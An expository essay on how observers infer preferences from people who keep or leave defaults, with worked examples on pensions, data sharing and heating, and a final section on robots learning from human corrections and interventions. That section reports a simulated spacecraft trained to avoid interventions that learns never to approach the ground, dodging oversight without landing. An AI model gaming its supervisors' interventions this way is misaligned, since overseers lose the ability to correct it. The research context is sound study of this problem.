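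Suppose a new parent doesn't know whether 19 or 21 degrees is better for a baby's room. From what they have read, they put the odds at 7 to 3 in favour of 21. The thermostat came set to 19, and they believe the manufacturer would pick the better temperature four times out of five. The default is therefore evidence for 19 at odds of 4 to 1. Combining it with what they have read leaves a 37% chance that 21 is better, so the parent keeps 19. If the thermostat had come set to 21, the same parent would have kept 21, with more confidence.

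Keeping the default here is evidence of how much the parent trusts the manufacturer. It reveals little about the parent's own information, only that this information did not favour 21 by more than 4 to 1. Changing the default shows either that the parent's own information was stronger than the advice the default implied, or that the parent didn't believe the default was advice.

McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein established this explanation in 2006 with four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. Their paper, *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, concludes that default effects arise partly because a policymaker's choice of default can reveal the policymaker's attitude. A preregistered replication with 602 Americans, *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, repeated three of the four experiments and obtained the same results. Participants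 more willing to donate their own organs were more likely to think that others should donate and that enrolment should be the default. Other participants inferred from the default what the policymaker wanted.

The replication also included a version with no default. People still guessed at the policymaker's attitudes, and a default of "not enrolled" seemed to them closer to having no default than a default of "enrolled" did. So people are more likely to take automatic enrolment as a recommendation than being left out by default. If they follow it, staying enrolled under an opt-out rule reveals less about their own views than staying out under an opt-in rule. These three experiments measured what people infer from a default, but not how often that inference makes them keep it.

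A default can have a large effect without being taken as advice. Employees at Roshan knew that a lottery had decided their starting rate, so it carried no recommendation. In one comparison, only 6 of the 472 employees actively chose 5%, the rate the company had given half the staff, and most people who opted in chose the maximum of 10%. When researchers asked employees why they had stayed at their default, nobody mentioned the employer.

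A default can also change people's beliefs by affecting what they try. Of the Google users who accepted $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 33% chose to keep it afterwards, or about 19% of everyone who received the offer. Only 1.2% had chosen Bing when asked without having tried it. Of those who kept it, 66% said it was better than they had expected. Similarly, among Roshan employees with no extra payments, 50% of those who had started at 5% chose to continue saving at the end, compared with 34% of those who had started at 0%. Across the whole experiment, employees who had started at 5% were also less likely to say they were too short of money to save.

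Nearly all the Google users originally chose Google when asked directly, so the effort of opting out and inattention explain little of their choice, and an observer could safely predict that they would choose it again. But a sizeable minority chose it because they had a poor opinion of Bing, which they had hardly used. If an assistant inferred from their choice that they prefer Google, the inferred preference would partly reflect that belief about Bing.

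### Treating the default as a reference point

People often mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size. If they measure gains and losses relative to the default, they leave it only when the gains are greater than λ times the losses, where λ is greater than 1.

Suppose that moving the heating from 19 to 21 degrees gives a resident comfort worth 10 and uses fuel worth 7. A resident who weighs gains and losses equally ends up at 21 wherever the dial starts. If λ is 2, so that losses count double, a resident who starts at 19 counts the fuel as a loss of 14 and stays at 19. One who starts at 21 could save fuel worth 7 by turning the heating down, but counts the lost comfort as 20 and stays at 21.

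Keeping the default shows that the gains from leaving were no more than λ times the losses, which may be true of every option the resident would seriously consider. Leaving shows that the gains exceeded λ times the losses. Loss aversion discourages leaving much as the effort of opting out does, but its effect grows with what the resident has to give up, so making the dial easier to reach would not reduce it.

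Here the default may change how much the resident wants the options, whereas a default taken as advice changes what they believe about them. Goldin and Reck's method for recovering preferences assumes that the default does not alter the preference itself, and they include reference points among the features of a decision that can satisfy this assumption. That is reasonable if the resident overestimates how much the lost warmth will hurt and would be fine a day later. But if starting at 21 would make the resident keep suffering more from the loss, they have one preference when the dial starts at 19 and another when it starts at 21, so the assistant has no single underlying preference to find.

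This explanation has the least direct evidence in the savings experiment, which was not designed to isolate it. Blumenstock and colleagues checked several versions of it against their data. If employees had taken their old spending as the reference point, those who started at 5% with no extra payment should have gone back to zero to protect it, but 36% stayed at 5%. Fear of losing the employer's extra payments also cannot explain why the default worked on people who weren't offered any. The researchers could not rule out that employees adopted the assigned rate as their reference point for both saving and spending as soon as they heard it.

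### The same inaction, different losses

The reason also determines whether someone who keeps a default is worse off for it. In *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015) modelled American workplace pensions, using realistic numbers. In their models, people keep the default because of opt-out costs, procrastination, inattention or anchoring, where the default pulls a person's judgement of the right amount towards itself. The default contribution rate that was best for employees, and how much the choice of rate mattered, depended on the model.

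Handel's $2,032 could reflect a real opt-out cost or inattention, and employees would behave the same way and leave the same amount of money unclaimed in either case. If the whole amount is a real opt-out cost, changing plans is as unpleasant to the average employee as losing that much money. Employees who stay put are then making a sensible decision, and forcing them to change would leave them no better off. If the cause is inattention, they are losing $2,032 a year for nothing.

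The same applies to a resident who leaves the heating at 19 degrees but would be more comfortable at 21:

| Why the resident keeps 19 | What the resident loses by it |
|---|---|
| Getting up is unpleasant | Nothing, because the extra warmth is worth less than the effort |
| Never thinks about the dial | The full value of the extra warmth |
| Keeps putting it off | The value of the extra warmth every evening, less the effort of changing the dial once |
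| Takes 19 as expert advice | Nothing if the advice is good, otherwise the value of the extra warmth |
| Would feel the extra fuel as a loss | Possibly nothing, depending on whether the feeling would last |

An observer who knows the right model may still not know what is best for the person. A procrastinating employee puts heavy weight on the cost of switching today but would happily commit to switching next month. If the analyst counts only plans made in advance, the delay is a mistake. If the analyst also counts today's reluctance, the employee's choices give conflicting evidence about which option is better. Bernheim and colleagues call this problem normative ambiguity, and they find that its size depends on both the model and which choices the analyst accepts as evidence of welfare.

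They did find some agreement between the models, with reasonably robust arguments for setting the default either at the highest contribution rate that the employer matches or at zero. Those two rates are far apart, so an adviser choosing between them would still need a view about why employees keep the default.

### Inferring the reason along with the preference

An observer who doesn't know why someone kept a default can infer the reason together with the preference. Evans and colleagues did this for false beliefs and time inconsistency, the tendency to make plans and then abandon them. Each candidate explanation in their model specifies what the person values, what they believe about the world, how steeply they discount the future, whether they foresee their own lapses, and how noisy their choices are. The observer calculates how likely the behaviour is under each explanation and applies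 Bayes' rule to all of them at once.

In the model, a reward that is d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where a larger k means steeper discounting. With k = 1 and steps of one day, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to them today. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, so they plan to wait for the larger sum and then change their mind on day 30. A sophisticated person foresees this change and acts in advance to avoid the temptation, while a naive person does not foresee it.

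The simulated diners from the first section show how this can reveal a preference. A naive diner sets off for the vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. The final choice suggests a taste for doughnuts, but the route does not, because another branch of the same chain was closer to the starting point. Under the model, the diner either chooses very erratically or values the café more than doughnuts, but not by enough to resist a nearby doughnut. A sophisticated diner takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop.

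The inference also depends on what the diner believed. Perhaps the diner took the longer route to reach a noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the café. If the observer thinks the diner probably believed the shop was open, the route is evidence that the diner likes noodles best. If the diner knew it was closed, the observer learns nothing from the route about whether the diner likes noodles.

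An assistant that sees a thermostat left at its default of 19 degrees could consider four explanations: the resident likes 19, or they like 21 but never think about the setting, keep putting off the change, or assume the manufacturer knows best. All four predict that the dial will stay at 19, but other behaviour can help to separate them. If the resident opens the heating app at six one evening, looks at the temperature and closes the app again, inattention becomes a poor explanation for that evening. If they also put on a jumper, contentment with 19 degrees becomes a poor explanation too.

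To compare their model with human judgement, Evans and colleagues showed 120 people the diners' routes, along with earlier trips that suggested a preference for the vegetarian café. These people rated giving in to temptation or avoiding it as the most plausible explanation. Other participants, who saw a route without this background and wrote their own explanations, mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation. The model ranked the explanations similarly, because temptation fits the routes only if the values of the café and the doughnuts fall within a narrow range.

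In the last experiment, 50 people saw the diner go to the doughnut shop twice and the café once. 54% of them thought the diner preferred the café, close to the model's probability of 0.59. The margin of error was seven points, so the result is also compatible with an even split. Agreement with human judges is a limited test because people can share the model's mistakes. Evans and colleagues list finding an alternative test as a priority for further work.

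## Recovering preferences from people who go against the default

An observer can sometimes infer preferences without knowing why people keep a default. If two similar groups face opposite defaults, the people who go against the default in each group show how preferences divide among everyone whose choice doesn't depend on the default. Goldin and Reck worked out how to make this inference and the assumptions it requires. The figures here come from their 2018 working paper, an earlier version of the article they published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020.

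Their example is an imaginary internet company that wants to use its customers' data to target advertising. If the company has to ask permission first (opt-in), 40% of customers let it use their data. If it can use the data unless a customer objects (opt-out), 65% let it. Most customers seem to prefer privacy under opt-in and sharing under opt-out.

### What the method assumes

Inferring preferences this way requires assuming that the default doesn't change which option a person prefers. The default can make an option take more effort to choose, as long as it doesn't change how much the person likes the outcome. The assumption would fail if customers took the default as advice and changed their minds about sharing.

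The default each person faces must also be assigned as if at random. Otherwise, a difference between the two groups' choices might come from differences between the people rather than from the default. The company could not learn much by comparing opt-in customers in one country with opt-out customers in another.

Goldin and Reck then assume that consistent choosers, who would pick the same option whichever one was the default, prefer what they pick. Economists traditionally assume this of everyone, and Goldin and Reck drop it only for people whose choice depends on the default. The assumption fails for consistent choosers if some other bias causes the same mistake under both defaults. For example, an employee who gives too much weight to today's pay might stay out of a pension under either default and later regret it. Procrastination is less of a problem, because employees who go against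 the default have still picked what they prefer if they choose well once they make the decision.

The last assumption is that making an option the default never causes anyone to reject it. This rules out "defiers", such as a customer who would agree to share if asked but objects when they find that the company has assumed consent.

### From two defaults to a preference

Under these assumptions, there are only three kinds of customer:

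| Kind of customer | Under opt-in | Under opt-out | Share of customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shares | Acts to share | Keeps the default | 40% |
| Always declines | Keeps the default | Acts to decline | 35% |
| Goes along with the default | Declines | Shares | 25% |

Customers who go along with the default decline under opt-in, so the 40% who share under opt-in must be people who always share. Likewise, the 35% who decline under opt-out must be people who always decline. Because the company assigned the policies as if at random, both percentages describe the whole customer base, and we can add them. So 75% of customers are consistent, and 53% of those (40/75) prefer sharing.

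For any pair of options, let Y(0) be the share of people who choose an option when it is not the default, and Y(1) the share who choose it when it is. Then:

Share of people who are consistent = Y(0) + 1 − Y(1)

Share of consistent people who prefer the option = Y(0) / (Y(0) + 1 − Y(1))

The observer never has to see the same person under both defaults, or to know which individuals are consistent.

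Data from a single default would give a badly wrong answer. Under opt-out, customers can act only by declining, so an observer who ignored inaction would conclude that every customer with a real preference wants privacy. Under opt-in, the same observer would conclude that they all want to share. Each departure is good evidence about the person who made it, but everyone who departs from a given default does so in the same direction, so adding more customers would not correct the error. Similarly, if a heating assistant always starts at its lowest setting, people can depart from the default only by turning the heating up.

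Even when some customers get each default, the observer has to compare rates of departure, not numbers of people. If the company puts 900 customers on opt-out and 100 on opt-in, 315 (35%) will act to decline and 40 (40%) will act to share. Only 11% of the departures will favour sharing, because only 100 customers could depart in that direction.

Averaging everyone's choices cannot replace the formula, even when equal numbers face each default. Survey researchers often use a similar average when answers depend on how a question is worded. They assign the wordings at random and pool the responses. Goldin and Reck, in *The analysis of survey data with framing effects*, show that this generally does not measure anything useful. People who go along with the wording split evenly between the two answers, which pulls the average towards 50%. Suppose that 60% of voters have a firm view on a referendum,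 and 70% of those are in favour. If the other 40% agree with whatever the wording suggests, the pooled result is 62% in favour. A proposal that needed a two-thirds majority would fail on the pooled result, although it would pass among voters with a firm view.

### What one customer's choice shows

If a customer declines under opt-out, the company knows that this customer prefers privacy. It learns less from a customer who does nothing. Of every 65 who leave the sharing default in place, 40 would share under either default and 25 go along with whichever default they are given. If those 25 have the same mix of preferences as the consistent customers, 82% of the 65 prefer sharing. The figure would be 62% if all 25 preferred privacy and 100% if none did.

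People who keep the default may have chosen it deliberately. Goldin and Reck point out in their *Online Appendix* (2018) that someone may decide whether to look at the options based on how much they expect to gain. Suppose a customer expects to prefer privacy but would find sharing better after looking into it. Under opt-out, this customer checks the settings and leaves sharing on. Under opt-in, the customer sees no reason to check and does not share. The customer follows the default in both cases, even though the choice under opt-out was deliberate and correct. The company cannot distinguish this customer from one who never looked at the settings.

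### If some people defy the default

A defier shares under opt-in and declines under opt-out. The formula counts defiers as consistent choosers, equally on both sides, so its result is too close to 50%.

If 10% of the company's customers were defiers, 30% would always share and 25% would always decline, so 55% of the consistent customers would prefer sharing. The data allow at most 35% defiers, and at that limit the few consistent customers would all prefer sharing. The proportion of consistent customers who prefer sharing is therefore between 53% and 100%. Defiers make the size of this majority uncertain, but they can't change which option most consistent customers prefer.

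When some customers defy the default, most customers can share their data under both opt-in and opt-out even though most prefer privacy. Suppose that 55% share under opt-in and 65% under opt-out. This could happen if 20% always share, 45% go along with the default and 35% defy it. If everyone who goes along or defies would be happier with privacy, then 80% of customers prefer privacy.

An observer can't test for defiers directly without seeing the same people under both defaults. But if any group chose an option less often when it was the default, that group must contain defiers. In the pension data, participation rose in every demographic group, which is reassuring but not conclusive, because it shows only that employees who went along with the default outnumbered any defiers in each group.

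### The pension estimates

Goldin and Reck applied the method to the company Madrian and Shea studied, where participation was 49.1% before the switch to automatic enrolment and 85.9% after it. So 49.1% of employees would enrol under either default and 14.1% would stay out under either, which makes 63.2% consistent. Of these consistent employees, 77.7% preferred enrolment, with a standard error of 0.6 percentage points.

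The two groups of employees were similar, but those hired after the switch were younger and lower paid. About 58% of the 5,702 later hires earned less than $30,000, compared with 48% of the 4,185 hired before the switch. Lower-paid employees were less keen on the pension, so participation under opt-out would probably have been a little higher if the groups had matched exactly.

There is less reason to worry that employees took the default as advice. If they had, employees hired under the old rule should have moved towards the new default contribution rate, and they did not.

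The remaining 36.8% of employees went along with the default, so their choices say nothing about what they wanted. If s is the share of them who preferred enrolment, the share of all employees who preferred it is:

Y(0) + s · (Y(1) − Y(0))

With no further assumptions, s can be anything from 0 to 1, so between 49.1% and 85.9% of all employees preferred enrolment. Getting a narrower range requires an assumption about the people who went along:

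| Assumption | Of those who went along, share preferring enrolment | Of all employees, share preferring enrolment |
|---|---|---|
| None, and some employees may be defiers | 0–100% | 35.0–100% |
| No defiers | 0–100% | 49.1–85.9% |
| No defiers, and no keener on enrolment than consistent employees | 0–77.7% | 49.1–77.7% |
| No defiers, and just as keen as consistent employees | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| No defiers, and just as keen as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
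| No defiers, and go along because they have little to gain by acting | 56.1% | 69.2% |

### Who goes along, and what they want

Consistent choosers are a self-selected group, so their preferences may not be typical. In the pension data, groups with a larger share of consistent employees also had stronger preferences for enrolment. Employees earning over $50,000 were 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those earning under $20,000. Among consistent employees, the higher earners were also 41 points more likely to prefer enrolment. This is good evidence against assuming that employees who followed the default were as keen to enrol as the consistent ones.

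Matching reduces the problem by applying the formula separately to each kind of employee. Suppose a firm has equal numbers of higher-paid and lower-paid staff. Among the higher-paid, 72% enrol under opt-in and 92% under opt-out, so 80% are consistent and 90% of those prefer enrolment. Among the lower-paid, 20% enrol under opt-in and 70% under opt-out, so 50% are consistent and 40% of those prefer enrolment. Applying the formula to the whole firm gives 71%, because the higher-paid make up most of the consistent group. If consistent and inconsistent staff within each pay group have the same preferences, the correct figure for all staff is the average of 90% and 40%, or 65%.

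Goldin and Reck matched on pay, age, sex and race, which lowered the estimate for all employees from 77.7% to 75.0%. Matching can't correct for anything missing from the records. If people who are good with money are both more likely to want a pension and less likely to go along with a default, the matched estimate is still too high.

It may also be wrong if employees keep the default because of the opt-out cost. Those who keep the default are then nearly indifferent, and should be more evenly divided than people with strong preferences.

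As a rough calculation for the whole workforce, suppose that employees' gains from enrolling follow a bell curve, with positive gains for those who prefer to enrol and negative gains for those who don't. Under opt-in, the 49.1% who enrol have gains above the opt-out cost. Under opt-out, the 14.1% who leave would lose more than that cost by staying. Both figures fit only if the average gain is 0.53 and the opt-out cost is 0.55, both in standard deviations. On that curve, 70% of all employees prefer to enrol, but only 57% of those who would go along with either default do.

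Goldin and Reck made this calculation separately for each demographic group, which gave 69.2% for all employees and 56.1% for those who followed the default. They call it a bounded rationality model, in which people save mental effort when little is at stake. The 69.2% estimate is less precise than the matched one, with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points compared with 0.8.

The model assumes that everyone in a group has the same opt-out cost. If costs vary a lot, some people with strong preferences also keep the default because opting out is very hard for them. The more the costs vary, the closer the model's estimate gets to the matching estimate, so Goldin and Reck treat the two as opposite extremes of the same model. In the plan with a 12% default that Beshears and colleagues studied, far fewer people kept the default than usually keep lower ones, which suggests that the stakes do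 matter. The true figure for this company may therefore be below 75%.

The formula also implies that most consistent employees under 30 who earned less than $20,000 preferred not to enrol. That could be a sensible choice, because employees had to stay two years to keep the employer's contributions. Preferences for enrolment were much stronger in demographic groups whose members tended to stay that long, and retention accounted for over 90% of the variation between groups. Goldin and Reck take this as a sign that they had measured real preferences. But impatient people may leave jobs sooner and also undervalue a pension, so the pattern does not rule out a bias that affects choices under both defaults.

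Employees who went along with the default are also the ones whose outcomes depend on which default the company picks. In the last two estimates in the table, more than half of them prefer enrolment, although the 56.1% estimate has a standard error of 4.7 points and so is not clearly above half. Counting people ignores how much each of them gains or loses. To measure that, an analyst would need to see how choices change with the price of an option, for example when employers contribute different amounts.

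### Making the default easier to resist

Another way to learn about people who go along with the default is to change how many of them there are. Goldin and Reck call anything that does this without changing preferences a "decision quality instrument". A company might reduce the number by giving randomly chosen customers a shorter privacy form. An experimenter might increase it by hurrying people or making them remember a ten-digit number while they choose.

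In Goldin and Reck's example, the results might look like this:

| | Long form | Short form |
|---|---|---|
| Share data under opt-in | 40% | 45% |
| Share data under opt-out | 65% | 50% |
| Consistent customers | 75% | 95% |
| Consistent customers who prefer sharing | 53% | 47% |

The short form makes another 20% of customers consistent. The share who always share data rises by only 5 points, so just a quarter of these newly consistent customers prefer sharing. Only 5% of customers still go along with the default, so between 45% and 50% of all customers prefer sharing. With the long form alone, the company could only have placed the figure between 40% and 65%, and might have guessed 53%.

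The short form must not make anyone less consistent or change what anyone wants. A change in paperwork probably doesn't change what people want, but a consultation like the one in the Afghan savings experiment might, since an adviser may persuade people as well as help them. The estimate also becomes unreliable if the change affects few people.

Goldin and Reck had no such variation in the pension data. They suggest that an employer could create it by giving some employees financial counselling or a simpler enrolment process.

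### More than two options

The method extends to ordered options, such as temperatures or contribution rates, by splitting them into a series of two-way choices. For heating, the observer could ask whether the resident ends up above 19 degrees, then above 20, and so on. If raising the default never lowers the final temperature, Goldin and Reck can place the resident's ideal between the final temperatures under a low default and a high one.

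But a higher default can lead to a lower choice, as it did for the resident in the first section, who chose 21 degrees when the default was 19 but stayed at 20 when the default was 20. An observer who compared the resident's choices under these two defaults would place the ideal temperature in the wrong range or find no range at all. Some employees in the American pension plans that raised their default rate seem to have responded the same way.

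For a resident who behaves like this, the observer can avoid the problem by using defaults on either side of the ideal, such as 17 and 25 degrees, although the resident will have some uncomfortable evenings.

### When preferences cannot be recovered

A customer who shares under opt-out and declines under opt-in has made conflicting choices. Goldin and Reck assume that this customer has a preference that the default hides. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) makes no claim about hidden preferences and ranks one option above another for a person only if the person never chooses the lower-ranked option when the other is available.

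Bernheim and Rangel's approach gives the same answer as Goldin and Reck's assumption for a consistent customer, but gives no ranking for a customer who goes along with the default. They accept that ambiguity. They prove that their rankings are never circular, and that any other rule that never overrules a person's choices is less able to separate good options from bad ones.

This depends on treating the default as separate from the options. Otherwise "sharing by default" and "sharing by request" would be different options, and the customer's choices would not conflict. To decide whether a feature belongs to an option, Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether it would stay the same if someone else made the decision. A red car is still red if another person chooses it, so colour belongs to the option. The moment at which a person chooses means something else when another person is choosing,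 so they treat it as part of the situation, along with which option is the default.

An analyst can resolve some conflicts by disregarding certain choices, for instance because the person was confused or manipulated. If the analyst disregards everything customers did under opt-out, their preferences are inferred from their opt-in choices alone. But the choices themselves don't show which ones to disregard, and Bernheim and Rangel want analysts to state and justify such decisions.

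Applying the rule also requires knowing what each person would do under both defaults, and companies usually observe only one. Goldin and Reck showed how to recover preferences for a population without this information, provided their extra assumptions hold.

People who go along with the default may have no preference to recover. Hausman, in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, points to findings in behavioural economics that people do not have a stable ranking of their alternatives. Goldin and Reck allow for this view, on which the finding that 77.7% of consistent employees preferred enrolment is the final result and the estimates for all employees have no meaning.

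Unlike Bernheim and Rangel, Benkert and Netzer (2015), in *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, assume that each person has a true preference and that the observer knows exactly how the situation distorts it. They ask whether observing the person in enough different situations would reveal the preference.

If someone always takes the default, an observer can never learn which default would be best for them, or even rule one out, because they would behave the same way whatever they wanted. In Benkert and Netzer's framework, this person has a true preference, but their choices don't reveal it. Bernheim and Rangel's framework also gives no ranking for this person, because their choices under different defaults conflict.

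Other people are just as visibly influenced, but their choices still reveal what they want. Benkert and Netzer give the example of a shopper who sees four products, A, B, C and D, with two on each page of search results. The shopper takes the best available product on the first page and turns to the second page only if everything on the first is out of stock. If A and B are on the first page, an observer can learn from repeated choices that the shopper prefers A to B, and C to D. If A and D are on the first page, the observer can learn that the shopper prefers A to D, and C to B. A and C must therefore be the shopper's two favourites. The site should put them on the first page, even though the observer doesn't know which of the two the shopper prefers.

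Now suppose the shopper instead reads down a list and takes the first product that is good enough, and only A and C are good enough. The order of the list always decides between them, so no amount of data shows which one the shopper prefers. Both shoppers favour whatever comes first, and an observer who assumed the wrong process would misjudge what more data could reveal.

Even when a preference is recoverable in principle, finding it can take many observations. Benkert and Netzer prove that with four options, the observer may need to watch the person in up to 23 different situations to find the best one. With ten options, the maximum is over 3.6 million. In the search example, the observer never needs more than three.

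All of this assumes that the observer knows how the person decides. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't establish this. Benkert and Netzer add that even if an observer could recover the preference under each of two theories of how the person decides, they may be unable to recover it without knowing which theory is true.

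## What robots learn from corrections, silence and an undisturbed room

When a robot works under supervision, the default is whatever it will do next if nobody intervenes. People depart from that default by pushing the robot's arm, taking the controls or pressing a stop button. For the robot to learn from these interventions, engineers have to assume a theory of when and why people step in, because they can't infer one from behaviour alone. They have often tested their methods on simulated people who follow the assumed theory exactly. Recent experiments have compared the theories with what real people do.

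### A push as evidence about the reward

Robots traditionally treated a person's push as a disturbance, giving way while it lasted and then returning to their planned path. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that carries a coffee mug too high above a table. Someone pushes the arm down so that the mug won't break if it falls. If the robot returns to its old path, the person has to keep pushing until the task is over. Bajcsy and colleagues proposed that the robot instead take the push as a sign that its reward function was wrong.

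In their model, the reward is a weighted sum of features of the path, such as height above the table and distance from the person. The robot knows the features but not the weights. It assumes that people choose pushes by the exponential rule that reward-rational choice also uses. Calculating this exactly would take too long during a movement, so the robot uses an approximation. It bends its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, treats the result as the path the person wanted, and adjusts the weights:

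new weights = old weights + α · (features of corrected path − features of planned path)

Here α sets how far the weights move each time. The robot then replans the rest of the movement with the new weights.

Suppose the robot measures the mug's height at ten points along the path and plans to keep it at 40 centimetres, so the heights total 400. A push lowers the last four points by five centimetres each, and the total falls to 380. If α is 0.01, the weight on height falls by 0.2, and the robot will prefer lower paths from then on. But if the push also brings the mug two centimetres closer to the person at those four points, the weight on distance from the person falls by 0.08, although the person may not have wanted the mug closer. Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with many features would have to work out which one the person meant to correct.

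The planned path is the baseline in this formula. If nobody pushes the robot, the two paths are identical and the weights stay the same, so it learns nothing from being left alone.

Ten people with technical backgrounds tested the method by pushing a robot arm as it carried a cup. They had to make the arm keep the cup upright, carry it closer to the table or steer it away from a laptop. When the robot learned from their pushes, they spent less effort and time pushing, and the robot came closer to the intended movement. They rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.7 for a robot that did not learn.

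Because the researchers had no access to anyone's preferences, they chose the objectives themselves and showed participants the movement to aim for. The study is therefore good evidence that a robot can recover a known goal from deliberate pushes, but it doesn't show how well everyday pushes reflect what people want.

### Silence as "good enough"

A robot that learns only from pushes ignores most of its experience, since people usually leave it alone for long stretches. In *Learning from Interventions* (2020), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues suggested learning from those stretches too. They assumed that a supervisor leaves the robot alone while its behaviour is good enough, even if the supervisor would have acted differently, and takes over as soon as it isn't. This is a cautious way to interpret silence, much like the opt-out cost rule for people who keep a default.

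The journal version, *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), explains how to turn this assumption into training data. The method learns a cost for each action in each situation, and every takeover divides the recording into three parts:

| Part of the recording | What the method assumes | What the learned cost must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in control, well before the takeover | The action was good enough | Below a fixed threshold |
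| Robot in control, just before the takeover | The action was bad | Above the threshold |
| Person in control | The person chose the right action | Lower than for any other action |

The designer has to decide how long "just before" lasts. In tests with a one-tenth-scale self-driving car, Spencer and colleagues used the last 15 steps, or about three metres of driving. If the period is too short, the method labels the manoeuvre that caused the trouble as acceptable, and if it is too long, the method labels driving that the supervisor had no objection to as bad.

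Spencer and colleagues compared their method with HG-DAgger, which learns only from what the person does after taking over. Both methods taught the car to turn right without hitting anything. HG-DAgger needed slightly less human driving (223 recorded steps against 311), but its car weaved, and its steering was nearly twice as jerky as the human driver's. Spencer and colleagues' method also learned from the periods when nobody intervened, and its steering was only about 20% jerkier than the human's. Those periods supplied examples of ordinary driving, whereas HG-DAgger had learned mostly from emergency recoveries.

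However, the researchers had told the driver to intervene as consistently as possible, based on jerkiness and the risk of collision. Silence meant "good enough" in this experiment partly because of that instruction.

Other simulations used less suitable supervisors. One who hardly ever intervened taught the car very little, and one who intervened at the slightest fault stopped it from making mistakes it could have learned from. In a racing game, the simulated supervisor often gave very different scores to situations that looked alike. The car learned quickly at first but then stopped improving, because some bad situations were labelled as good and some good ones as bad.

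### What the person expects the robot to do

A supervisor who waits to see a mistake may be too late to prevent it. People therefore often act on a prediction, and Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, built this into their model of interventions. The person compares their own preferred action with what they expect the robot to do:

P(person steps in) = Φ(Q(own action) − average Q(expected robot actions) − c)

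Q is the total value of an action, as before, and c is the effort of stepping in, which acts like the effort of opting out of a default. Φ (phi) is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability, such as 0 into 50% and 2 into 98%.

Korkmaz and Bıyık give the example of a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a worktop. People are more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because more is at stake. But their trust in the robot matters as well. Suppose that c is 1 and that the person could certainly avoid the jar by taking over:

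| Jar | Chance of a collision, according to the person | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Probability of stepping in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 30% | 10 | 3 | 98% |
| Plastic | 30% | 2 | 0.6 | 34% |
| Glass | 6% | 10 | 0.6 | 34% |

In the last two rows, the person is equally likely not to intervene, in one case because the jar doesn't matter much and in the other because they trust the robot. The robot's true chance of hitting the jar doesn't affect the result. An observer who ignores the person's expectations will therefore mistake trust for indifference.

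MILE deals with this by training two neural networks together, one to represent what the person expects of the robot and the other what the person would do. In a study with ten participants, a robot arm had to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole, and people could take over at any time. MILE was better at predicting when they would take over than a neural network trained only to classify past interventions. In a separate test with one operator, a robot that at first could not do the task succeeded 80% of the time after four rounds of training, with three attempts in each.

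MILE assumes that people have an accurate idea of what the robot will do. The researchers helped make this true by showing participants three of the robot's attempts beforehand. They also acknowledge that the model accounts only for the current situation, whereas a person might wait to see whether the robot recovers.

A robot's track record can also affect supervisors in ways this model doesn't predict. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm as it put 64 coloured shapes into matching holes. Without correction, the robot would have succeeded in 75% of attempts for half the participants and 25% for the other half. The researchers expected people to trust the competent robot too much and miss some of its mistakes, and to correct the incompetent one unnecessarily.

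Instead, people tended to withhold necessary corrections from the incompetent robot and were more likely to give the competent one corrections it didn't need. If they had acted only on their expectations, as in MILE, they should have stepped in more when they expected less of the robot.

Fatigue is one possible explanation, since the incompetent robot needed 48 corrections and the competent one only 16. Another is that people gave up because they saw no improvement after many corrections. The researchers had told them that the robot was learning, but it was following a fixed script. In either case, silence was weaker evidence of approval when the robot was worse, which is when a learning system most needs feedback on its mistakes.

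### Many behaviours avoid intervention

A robot that its supervisors leave alone may not be doing what they want, even if they always step in for good reasons. RLIF, a method Jianlan Luo and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a robot to avoid interventions by giving it a negative reward when someone steps in and zero otherwise. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) identifies when this reward is enough to teach the task.

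Pronovost and colleagues describe each possible behaviour by how often it leads the robot to take each action in each situation. Together, the behaviours form a many-sided solid in a space with one dimension for each combination of situation and action. The intervention rate is a weighted average of these frequencies, so the behaviours with the lowest rate make up one face of the solid, which may be as small as a single corner. They measure how informative a supervisor's interventions are by the largest difference in true reward between any two behaviours on that face. The smaller the difference, the more the robot can learn by avoiding interventions.

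Only the best behaviour avoids intervention if a supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, but almost any behaviour avoids it if the supervisor stops only one dangerous move.

Suppose a resident likes 21 degrees, loses one point of comfort for each degree away from it, and overrides the heating assistant only when the temperature is below 17 or above 25. An assistant that has learned to avoid overrides could settle on any temperature between those limits, so the resident could lose up to four points. If the resident overrode any temperature more than half a degree from 21, they could lose at most half a point.

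Pronovost and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simulated spacecraft that had to land on the Moon. The supervisor stopped it when it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid the ground altogether, which prevented interventions but meant the spacecraft didn't land.

Their alternative, RIFT, starts from a prior policy, which is whatever the robot had learned before supervision began, often by imitating people. It penalizes interventions but also penalizes moving away from the prior policy:

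penalty = intervention rate + ω · divergence from the prior policy

This is the same kind of trade-off as in the reference-policy formula, with the prior as the baseline. Pronovost and colleagues prove that when ω is very small, interventions determine which behaviours are acceptable, and the prior determines which of those the robot adopts. The robot chooses among them as if its reward for an action were the logarithm of that action's probability under the prior. RLIF corresponds to a uniform prior, which gives the robot no reason to choose one acceptable behaviour over another.

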